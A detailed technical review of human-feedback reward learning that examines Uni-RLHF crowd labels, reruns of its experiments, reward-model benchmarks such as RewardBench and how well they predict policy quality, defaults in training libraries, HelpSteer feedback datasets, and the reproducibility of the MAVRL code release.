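For a simulated walker, Yuan and colleagues defined five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and likeness to a human. One record might be:

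(segment 1, segment 2, [(1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 0)])

Here the first robot is faster and more human-like, the second holds its torso higher, and the two are equal in stride and leg preference.

Some feedback can't be interpreted from the record alone. A rating of 2 is the highest score on a three-level scale but a low one on a ten-level scale, and readers need the list of attributes to know that the fourth pair above refers to torso height. Uni-RLHF also has no encoding for demonstrations, corrections or stops, although RLHF-Blender's format covers demonstrations and corrections.

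### How the crowd learned the task

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each annotator received a description of the task, rules for judging it and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. For Atari games, annotators also had to play for at least ten minutes. During collection, the team checked answers against a small set of expert labels, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold and rewrote unclear instructions.

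To test these steps, the team had experts label 300 segments of a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. It then collected five sets of crowd labels, each covering 100 segments, under three conditions. Some annotators saw only the description, others also saw the examples, and a third condition added the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

The 98% figure mainly measures how well people followed the experts' rules. The instructions for this task rank three criteria: reaching the finish line, then avoiding collisions, then speed. The filter also removes labels because they disagree with experts, so it is almost certain to raise agreement. Agreement could be lower on tasks that need more judgement, such as deciding whether a robot is walking "abnormally", but the team reports no such test for the other tasks.

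Filtering out annotators can also change the majority judgements in a dataset. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from data for language models, which flipped the majority judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The Uni-RLHF datasets cover 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps, but they contain only 62,000 human answers. These consist of 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 attribute queries for the walker. Counting both clips in every pair gives 16.2 million steps. The project page by Yuan and colleagues lists 32 tasks, perhaps because it includes two mazes used to test keypoints.

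### Crowd labels, scripted labels and the true reward

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on the crowd's comparisons and on scripted labels, which a program produced from the ground-truth reward. They then trained policies on each learned reward and, as a reference, on the ground-truth reward. The policies learned from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour, through the offline algorithms IQL, CQL and TD3BC. The table gives normalised scores averaged over three seeds, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert.

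| Tasks | Algorithm | True reward | Scripted, ordinary network | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, ordinary network | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Walking and running robots | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Walking and running robots | TD3BC | 76.4 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Ant in a maze | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
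| Ant in a maze | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Ant in a maze | TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand | TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With IQL, the most consistent algorithm, crowd labels scored below scripted labels in all six comparisons, but by four points at most, which is a good result for untrained annotators. With TD3BC on the walking and running robots, scripted labels scored 23 points higher when the reward model was an ordinary network, but crowd labels scored 8 points higher when it was a transformer.

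The robot-hand averages are harder to interpret. They include three sets of expert recordings for which the paper lists no crowd labels, and these account for most of the total. Without them, the IQL average is 28.6 with the true reward, 19 to 23 with scripted labels and 21 to 22 with crowd labels. Nearly all of each remaining average comes from the two pen-turning datasets, because scores for opening doors and hammering nails are close to zero with all three kinds of reward.

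Crowd labels did best in the driving tasks, where researchers measured the share of trips completed. The average was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the hand-written reward, which had eight terms and took several rounds of adjustment. On the left turn, the success rate was 70% with crowd labels and 53% with the hand-written reward. In one example, the car trained on the hand-written reward hit the vehicle in front, while the one trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The researchers might have missed this advantage if they had scored the cars with the hand-written reward instead of success rates.

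That problem may affect the walking robots. Annotators were told to mark down a robot that was slipping, walking on one leg or about to fall, even if it had travelled further than the other. But the final score came from the environment's reward, which mainly favours moving forward. A policy that followed the annotators' rule could therefore lose points.

Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones in the five Atari games, but in Pong, Boxing and Enduro the gaps were well within the variation between runs. In Pong, for example, the scores were 18.6 and 18.5. The clearest gap was in Breakout, where crowd labels led to a score of 33.5 and scripted labels to 3.0. The team suggests that people notice details that the game's score doesn't reflect. The short clips, which last two seconds, may be part of the reason. If the ball hits no brick in either clip, a program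 that compares scores can't rank them, while a person can see which paddle is better placed.

### The same labels, run again

On hopper-medium-replay, a set of recordings from an agent learning to hop, the transformer scored far below the ordinary network with IQL but far above it with CQL. Because the labels and code are public, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could repeat these experiments, with five seeds instead of three, as baselines for the new reward model in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

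| Data and algorithm, with crowd labels | Reward model | Yuan and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay, IQL | Ordinary network | 87.1 | 91.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, IQL | Transformer | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, CQL | Ordinary network | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, CQL | Transformer | 53.0 | 1.8 |
| Hopper-medium, TD3BC | Ordinary network | 48.0 | 10.0 |
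| Hopper-medium, TD3BC | Transformer | 99.4 | 22.4 |

Both large gaps between the two reward models on hopper-medium-replay disappeared. Across all nine walking and running datasets, the transformer's average lead with TD3BC fell from 20 points to 8. With IQL, the ordinary network led by an average of 4 points in the first study, but the transformer led by 3 in the second. These figures are calculated from the individual scores because the transformer averages that Pang and colleagues report for IQL and TD3BC don't match those scores.

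The change in the IQL result probably came from something that all the runs in a study shared, such as a setting, a version of the code or a single reward model used for every seed. It could also be a misprint. Too few seeds can't explain it, because the transformer's runs agreed closely within each study, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the first and 2.3 in the second.

The original tables seem to contain copying errors. For the three two-legged walker datasets, the TD3BC scores with the true reward are identical to the IQL scores, including the standard deviations. Pang and colleagues list different values, and only theirs produce the published average of 76.45. In a separate test with 100 labels per method, two of the three maze scores match results from the main experiments with 2,000 labels, again including the standard deviations, and one of those results belongs to a different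 algorithm. A public file with the score of every run would let readers correct such errors.

### How much do the labels matter?

A benchmark for human feedback should give low scores when the feedback is poor or scarce. Pang and colleagues trained their new reward model on 2, 50 and 2,000 crowd comparisons per dataset. With IQL, the average scores over the nine datasets were 65, 77 and 79, respectively, compared with 82 using the true reward. Two comparisons contain very little information, so most of the score of 65 must come from something other than the feedback.

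Much of an offline agent's performance probably comes from the recordings it learns from. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, so an agent trained on good recordings can do well even with a bad reward. Researchers call this the survival instinct of offline learning. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoided D4RL for their main tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* because of this effect.

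Adding comparisons raises the score much more on some datasets than on others. For the two-legged walker with a mixture of medium and expert recordings, the score was 109 with two comparisons and 112 with 2,000, so that dataset is almost useless for comparing reward models. On hopper-medium-replay, the score rose from 34 to 88. An average over all nine datasets hides this difference. Training a policy with random labels would show which datasets are worth keeping.

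Human labels can also disagree with the reward used for scoring. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts' comparisons often differed from labels that a program computed. The experts may have taken into account something worthwhile that the reward misses, or they may have made mistakes. Researchers can't tell which from scores based on that same reward.

### A platform for five types, a benchmark for one

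All the results above use comparisons. Yuan and colleagues chose them for the large experiments because comparisons apply widely and annotators need little training. They ran smaller tests of attributes and keypoints, but no experiments with ratings or visual feedback.

For attributes, they trained one policy that takes target values as input, so a user can make the walker speed up or raise its torso during a run. They made three videos with different targets for human likeness and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like. All five picked the right video as most human-like, and four picked the right one as least human-like. Random guessing would produce five correct answers 0.4% of the time. With only three videos, the test shows that people could tell these clips apart, but not how reliably the policy follows its targets.

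For keypoints, annotators marked the important moments in recordings of an agent moving through a maze, and the policy received predicted keypoints as goals. The average score rose from 60 to 132 in a medium maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one. With three seeds and standard deviations of 25 to 60, the gain in the large maze could be due to chance.

Researchers cannot use any of these experiments to compare feedback types. The comparisons, attribute labels and keypoints all concern different recordings, so any difference in results could come from the task rather than the type of feedback.

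### Fixed datasets or live annotators?

A fixed dataset lets researchers change one part of a method while keeping the human answers the same, as the rerun by Pang and colleagues shows. It also supports experiments the original team didn't plan. For example, *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests labels from one set of recordings on behaviour from another.

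The main drawback of fixed data is its limited range of behaviour. When an agent acts in the environment instead of learning from recordings, it can reach situations that no annotator judged. Pang and colleagues used rewards learned from the fixed data to train new agents with PPO. When the reward model was an ordinary network, these agents scored below agents trained on the true reward in all nine cases. On the two-legged walker, using the medium recordings, they earned 94, while agents trained on the true reward earned 1,927. In the offline tests with the same recordings, IQL reached 74 with a crowd-trained network and 81 with the true reward. With PPO, the team's own reward models usually did better than the ordinary network, so the limits of the data were only part of the problem.

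Fixed labels also rule out methods that choose their own questions. Yang and colleagues left two such methods out of their tests on human data because nobody was available to answer new questions. The choice of questions can have a large effect. When Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of three selection rules on hopper-medium-replay, random pairs led to a score of 43, while pairs on which the reward models disagreed led to 63.

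Feedback collected during training can teach an agent behaviour that no recording contains. In another test of the platform, a simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips from 200 human comparisons. The walker kept training while people compared clips, and the program updated the reward model after every 50 new labels. The environment has no reward for flips, so the evidence that it learned them is a pair of videos. Another team could repeat the procedure, but its agent would behave differently and its annotators would see different clips.

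Fixed labels are therefore better for comparing loss functions or networks, because everything else can stay the same. Testing whether a method chooses good questions, or whether an agent will exploit its reward model, requires live annotators. Annotation time may not be a strong objection to live collection. At five seconds per answer, all 62,000 answers in Uni-RLHF would take 86 hours, less than one hour for each annotator. Longer clips and attribute questions would take more time, but probably not ten times as much.

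The labels in a fixed dataset also come from one group of annotators following one set of instructions, and the dataset's name may not identify either. Two papers could therefore report results with human labels on a dataset of the same name but have no labels in common. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) and Uni-RLHF both use the name "hopper-medium-replay-v2" for their human comparisons. In the former, domain experts compared 500 pairs of 100-step segments, whereas the Uni-RLHF set has 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs of 200-step segments.

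### Human data from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to reuse Uni-RLHF, though sometimes in a minor role. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used synthetic labels for their main experiments and the crowd labels in an additional test. They suggest that the crowd labels may mix several preference patterns. If so, a single reward model would fit an average that few annotators hold.

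New human data from these years mostly come from small studies of one feedback type. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. They often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, but agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips while the screen showed each clip's true return to help with close cases. In the kind of pair the paper illustrates, most still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. Showing the returns could still bias close decisions towards the clip with the higher return. The study also discouraged ties, which Uni-RLHF allows. A standard record of two segments and a label would not show that returns were displayed or that ties were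 discouraged.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public dataset for simulated control tasks in which the same people give several types of feedback on the same behaviour. Researchers could already collect a small one with Uni-RLHF's platform, which supports both comparisons and ratings. One set of 2,000 comparisons contains up to 4,000 clips, and rating each clip once, at ten seconds per clip, would take about 11 hours.

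## How far has standardisation gone for the reward models of language models?

Research on language models already has many of the shared tools that research on control tasks lacks. Reward models come in a common format, anyone can download them, and public leaderboards have ranked more than 100 of them. However, most of these tools are designed for pairwise comparisons, and a high leaderboard rank has been a poor predictor of which reward model trains the best policy.

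### One score for a whole response

When a language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. A language model's reward model usually gives the whole response a single score, whereas reward models for control tasks score every step.

Researchers usually build a reward model for language by copying a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and using the Bradley–Terry loss to train it on comparisons (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). The reward model therefore starts with most of what the language model learned about text, whereas reward models for simulated robots usually start from random weights.

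A reward model's score depends on the token at which it is read. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarisation and listed more than 20 such details. Their program reads the score at the end-of-text marker, which it finds by stepping back one place from the first padding token. In one of their examples, the score there is 0.65, but one token earlier it is 0.24 and two tokens earlier −1.83. Many programs also use the end marker as padding. With this search rule, such a program would read the score one token early and return 0.24. Huang and colleagues' own objection to the practice is that training then ignores the end marker, so the policy may never learn to stop writing.

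The biggest difference is that language models have no ground-truth reward. Simulated walkers come with a hand-written reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but nobody has written one for a good answer to a question. Researchers rely instead on test questions for which the better answer is known.

### How RewardBench scores a model

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The prompts cover ordinary chat (358), harder chat (456), safety (740), and mathematics and code (1,431). Many pairs have a reason for the choice that can be checked, such as a bug in the rejected program. Lambert and colleagues wanted such pairs because disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older test sets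 to 60–70%.

Even the overall score has two definitions. Lambert and colleagues averaged the four sections with a fifth, made of older test sets, at half weight. For the reward model ArmoRM this gives:

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) averaged only the first four sections, which would give ArmoRM a score of 90.8. The 1.8-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and fourth outside models in their results table.

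*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first version.

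Later papers have already changed the RewardBench 2 protocol. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts for tuning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also drops Ties and splits each set of four responses into three pairs, which raises the score for guessing to 50%. A judge that gets 88% of those pairs right could get anywhere from 64% to 88% of the original questions right, depending on whether its mistakes fall on different prompts or the same ones. Papers therefore need to state which protocol they used when they report a RewardBench 2 score.

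Benchmarks for other subjects also use the RewardBench name. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers mixed text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several more benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which covers subtle errors and bias towards style.

### Does a higher score lead to a better policy?

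How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues did this with 16 responses per prompt and 113 reward models, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got most of the 16 responses right, so the choice mattered less. The correlation may be lower for the language models people use now.

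Training a policy is a harder test of a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. The language model scored 54.1 before PPO. The table gives five of the results. Its last two columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model built from | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
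|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu comparisons | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu comparisons | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork comparisons | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu comparisons | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu comparisons with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Across all 17 reward models, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at about 0.7, but without the three trained on reversed labels, the correlation is about −0.7. The benchmark can evidently detect a broken reward model. Among the working ones, most high scorers in this sample were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts, and both differences hurt PPO. Reward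 models that matched the policy in both respects and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark all led to nearly the same PPO result, from 59.5 to 60.7.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlate negatively with the results of RLHF.

Lai and colleagues studied judges, which are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response, and suggest that accurate judges can still reason badly. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, got 87.9% and 88.5% of the RewardBench 2 pairs right, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had more often picked the right response for a poor reason, such as its use of bullet points when sympathy was what mattered. Accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks, while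 a stricter score that also required a sound reason reached 0.92 to 0.96.

That contrast is probably due in large part to RRM-32B. For the six other judges, whose policies' scores the paper tabulates, accuracy correlates with policy quality at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter score still correlates better, but by a much smaller margin. The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and marked the judges against them.

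Small samples weaken other evidence too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, the highest among three benchmarks. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

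### Training libraries and their defaults

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, lists TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat as common libraries, with TRL among the most widely used. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) studied seven libraries under active development, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had their method included in any of the seven.

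The same setting can have different names in different libraries. One limit on the size of updates is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. Differences in defaults are harder to notice. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting model. Malik and colleagues set the strength of that penalty to 0.05, but the default in TRL is zero.

Another default sets how the program averages the loss over tokens. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another has 90. Each token in the short response counts nine times as much as one in the long response if the program averages within each response first, but they count equally if it averages over all 100 tokens. Pan found that TRL switched to averaging over all tokens in August 2025, so two papers that report TRL's default settings may have used different losses.

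*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting standards, attributes gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on a mathematics test to correcting this averaging alone. Both baselines were models released by other groups, so other differences may have contributed. The paper also cites a bug report in which the reward curve changed between two minor versions of vLLM, the program that generates the responses, even with the same seed.

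Better-controlled evidence comes from teams that changed one part of their own setup:

- *Policy algorithm.* Wang and colleagues' 2024 study used one reward model and one set of prompts with two algorithms. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the policy scored 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. It started at 55.7. REINFORCE also made responses longer, but it kept a large lead on a second test that corrects for length.
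- *Learning rate and passes through the data.* In Malik and colleagues' trials, a second pass through the same comparisons raised one reward model's benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5. At a higher learning rate, it lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9.
- *Use of preference strength.* Wang and colleagues' annotators marked preferences as slight, clear or strong. Multiplying the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

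Comparisons between libraries are much rarer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compared only the speed of TRL and verl under similar settings, and found verl 2 to 2.5 times faster. *AlignTune* (2026) offers one interface to two training backends, partly because TRL's single backend makes controlled comparisons difficult. There appears to be no test of these libraries equivalent to the one that compared five PPO programs on Atari games.

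Huang and colleagues successfully replicated OpenAI's work but did not compare libraries. They trained models of three sizes with four seeds each, and the two larger sizes beat the model OpenAI had released, according to a language-model judge. They needed OpenAI's code as well as its paper. For the starting weights of the reward layer, the paper gives a spread of 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, but the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). If the width is 2,048, reading the paper's formula as a standard deviation makes the starting weights about 45 times too small.

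### Ratings, critiques and edits on the same responses

Most open recipes turn other kinds of feedback into comparisons before training. In a 2024 blog post on training open reward models, Xiong, Dong and Yang combined human rankings with ratings from people and from GPT-4. They converted the ratings to pairs by calling the higher-rated response the winner, and deleted pairs with equal scores. This makes the data uniform, but it discards how far apart the ratings were and makes it impossible to tell which type of feedback helped.

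The HelpSteer datasets, from the chip company NVIDIA, keep the types apart.

| Dataset | Ratings | Preferences | Written comments | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer2-Preference | Five qualities, each on a five-point scale | Yes, with strength | Reasons for each preference | No |
| HelpSteer3 | Five levels of helpfulness, stated in the comment | In a companion set | On 81,642 responses | Of 14,461 responses |

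HelpSteer2-Preference allows a comparison of ratings and preferences from people who judged the same responses. Multi-feedback research on control tasks still lacks such a comparison. Annotators rated two responses, then said which was better and why. Their preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response.

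Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. Squared error on the helpfulness ratings gave a RewardBench score of 93.0, and the strength-weighted comparison loss gave 92.7. This difference is within the benchmark's sampling error of about half a point. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave 93.7, a modest gain that came from human feedback and needed neither averaging nor a joint likelihood. The team filtered the data heavily, dropping the pairs on which annotators disagreed most and those with no clear overall preference, so the result may not hold for noisier labels.

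The written reasons did not help, since a model that learned to write out the full justification before choosing scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. Lai and colleagues had more success with reasons. During training, they rewarded their judge only if it chose the right response and a second model found that its reasoning matched a reference. Policies trained with the larger of their two judges averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the judge's training had checked only the choice. However, most of the reference reasons came from Gemini 3 Pro, so this is limited evidence that critiques written by people would help.

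Edits are the closest thing in this field to corrections. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators. Some wrote comments of 2 to 10 sentences on responses, and separate groups revised the responses to follow those comments. The researchers used the data mainly to train one language model to write such comments and another to make the edits. They also collected 3,274 cases in which one editor ignored the comments and another followed them, as examples of bad and good edits. People's edits evidently need checking before anyone assumes, as in the control-task studies, that a correction is better than the original.

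Developers usually use demonstrations at an earlier stage, to train the language model itself to imitate example responses, rather than to train the reward model. None of these datasets contains stop signals.

### What would carry over to control tasks

A common model format would partly carry over to control tasks. The tool *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which examines how reward models reach their scores, can load most reward models on the hosting site Hugging Face because they share one format. One exception, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate qualities and needed its own adapter. Such exceptions would be constant with control tasks, because a reward model for the hopper can't take the ant's observations as input. A control-task format would have to record the environment version, the order of the observations and the scale of the output. Scale matters for language models too, since Wang and colleagues'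 ratings model predicts values between about 0 and 4, while their best comparison model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

Checkpoints would also be easy to host for control tasks, because the reward models are small. Malik and colleagues could test older reward models on new prompts only because the developers had published the weights or provided access. Control-task checkpoints would be more useful for checking results than as a starting point for new agents. Even for language models, Malik and colleagues advise researchers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself, because it may not suit their policy.

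Leaderboards are the riskiest of the three. RewardBench was public, and its prompts ended up in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with it. The benchmark's labels were another problem. Wang and colleagues' best model trailed a Skywork model by 5.7 points on the harder chat section. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the parts labelled by people but 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, and Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other groups' models than for their own, which may mean that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

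In control tasks, unlike with language models, the built-in reward can label new test segments automatically, so a leaderboard could replace its test set every month. It could also rank trained policies instead of accuracy on pairs. Entrants to RewardBench may use any base model and any data, so its ranking shows which finished model is best, not which loss or feedback type is. To compare feedback types, a leaderboard would have to require every entrant to start from the same responses or segments, as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

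## What does releasing research code cost, and what does it make possible?

A paper can truthfully state that its code is available whether the release contains a few scripts or a record of every run. The release for MAVRL, a method that learns one reward function from several feedback types, is close to a full record. It contains the program, trained reward models, the settings and scores behind the main results, and scripts that rebuild most of the paper's tables and figures. A reader can use it to reproduce the same table in several ways, which differ greatly in the resources they require and in what they test.

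### Four ways to reproduce one table

Baur and colleagues support four kinds of check.

| What the reader does | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild tables and figures from stored scores | About a minute for everything | Copying mistakes and wrong averages |
| Load a published reward model and score it again | No published estimate | A stored score that does not belong to the stored model |
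| Train one model again with its published settings | About 15 seconds in a grid world, 15 minutes elsewhere | Training code that does not produce the published result |
| Repeat the whole search for settings | A computing cluster | Settings that won by luck |

One script runs the first check, but it skips any table or figure whose output file already exists. The release includes finished tables, so running the script without `--force` may rebuild nothing. Even a full rebuild shows only that the tables match the stored scores. If a bug had doubled every score before the program saved it, the rebuilt tables would still match the paper.

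For the second check, Baur and colleagues promise a score that is identical to the last bit on any machine. The promise is most plausible for the grid worlds, where a program can calculate the best policy for a given reward exactly. In the other environments, scoring a reward model normally means training a new agent on it, and training results can differ between machines, so a test of the promise would best start with those environments.

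The third check is a command that retrains one model and prints its new score next to the published one. Baur and colleagues report two minutes for a grid-world run, rather than 15 seconds, and about 4.5 seconds for the reward model alone. These figures probably cover different parts of the work, since most of the two minutes is spent training a policy to evaluate the reward.

The fourth check is far bigger because each of the two main tables needs 66 searches, one for every pairing of six environments with 11 combinations of feedback types. In the equal-budget table, each search covers 125 to 200 settings, with 20 seeds per setting in the grid worlds and 10 elsewhere. The total is about 124,000 to 198,000 training runs, of which only 990 use the winning settings.

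A reader could run a smaller check that the release does not list by retraining only the 990 winners, which would take about 85 hours on one machine at the published speeds. Using new seeds would also remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy trials. The reader would need to run the existing command in a loop, and might need to change it slightly because it looks up a published score for each seed.

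### Why the same seed can give a different score

A seed fixes a run's random choices but not its rounding. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds up thousands of products at every step, in an order set by the computer's mathematics library. Linux machines with Intel-style processors often use a different library from Macs with Apple's chips.

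PyTorch, which trains MAVRL's networks, has a setting that makes repeated runs agree, but Baur and colleagues explain that it works only within one type of machine. PyTorch normally trains networks using numbers with about seven significant digits, and results from different machines can differ in the last digit. That difference slightly changes one update, which changes the next, and after thousands of updates the network may settle on a different solution. In the sparse-reward grid world, where agents seem either to reach the goal or to fail completely, a seed that scored 100 on one machine could score 0 on another.

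Baur and colleagues say that the averages in the paper's tables smooth out these jumps, but averaging only 20 runs has a limited effect. Agents trained on comparisons alone scored 70 in the equal-budget test in that world, which fits 14 successes in 20 runs. If using a new machine in effect redrew all 20 outcomes, the average would change by 25 points or more about one time in eight. The real variation is probably smaller, because the feedback can stay the same. Still, anyone who retrains the models should decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a failure to reproduce the result, and compare whole sets of runs.

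### 500 hours and 270,000 hours

Metz and colleagues' estimate of 500 hours on a machine with four graphics cards and 64 processor cores comes to at most 32,000 core-hours, plus 2,000 hours of graphics-card time. The final MAVRL experiments took about 270,000 processor-hours. If a processor-hour means one hour on one core, those experiments would occupy the same 64 cores for nearly six months.

The study with the small grid worlds used about eight times as much processor time as the study with simulated humanoids. Much of the difference comes from searching for good settings for each combination of feedback types, a step that Metz and colleagues skipped. When a study includes such a search, publishing the best settings and trained models matters more than publishing the search program, since few people will run it.

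### Contradictions that the text cannot resolve

Metz and colleagues describe their settings in unusual detail, but listing the ant under two algorithms is not the only slip in their tables of settings. The tables also contradict their own captions and the rest of the paper:

- The table captioned as PPO settings gives the algorithm as SAC. It also lists a clip range and a number of epochs, which PPO needs and SAC does not, so the caption is probably right.

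- The table for the Meta-World robot arm names the ant as its environment.
- The driving table lists version 5 of two tasks, while the main text gives version 0.
- The PPO table says that reward normalisation was off. The appendix on agent training says that the program standardised rewards for PPO agents, and also that these agents used the settings in that table.

A careful reader can guess the answer to most of these, but the conflict over normalisation affects the experiment itself. Without standardisation, a feedback type could look bad only because the scale of its rewards made PPO train poorly. Both versions are plausible, and a reader can't tell from the text which one produced the published curves.

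The program would show which version it runs, but somebody could have changed a default after the experiments, so the best evidence is a settings file saved by the run itself. The MAVRL release includes the full training settings with each group of trained models.

The released code also helps resolve a contradiction in Baur and colleagues' paper. According to an appendix, all the later tests with altered environments and wrong annotator settings used the best models from the equal-budget search. But the script for the altered environments loads models from the other experiment, in which each feedback type had a fixed number of items. The test of wrong annotator settings also appears to use those models, since its baseline score for a demonstration alone in the cliff world is 80.4, which matches the fixed-amount experiment and not the 45.4 from the equal-budget search. So the appendix is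 probably wrong, and a reader can confirm this in minutes.

### The work of preparing and maintaining a release

Research code that works for the person who wrote it is rarely ready for others to use. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to provide the exact commands and software needed to reproduce their results, instructions for getting the data, and scripts for both the new method and the baselines. If the scripts leave out some experiments, authors should say which and why.

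MAVRL's release meets most of this, and its gaps are in the parts that are tedious to finish. Two of its illustrations are stored pictures because the models needed to redraw them are due in a later release. The MCMC baseline is written in a second programming language, Julia, so rerunning it requires installing and understanding another set of tools.

Released code still takes work after publication, as users report bugs and ask for help. Maintainers can run out of time for that work long before people stop using the code. When Gleave and colleagues described the imitation library in 2022, its maintainers had approved 103 changes in six months, but that pace had fallen sharply by mid-2025.

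Gleave and colleagues also compared their library with six other programs for learning from demonstrations or comparisons. The table shows the programs as they were in 2022.

| Program | Built on | Time since last change | Changes approved in six months | Share of code tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | PyTorch | Under a week | 103 | 98% |
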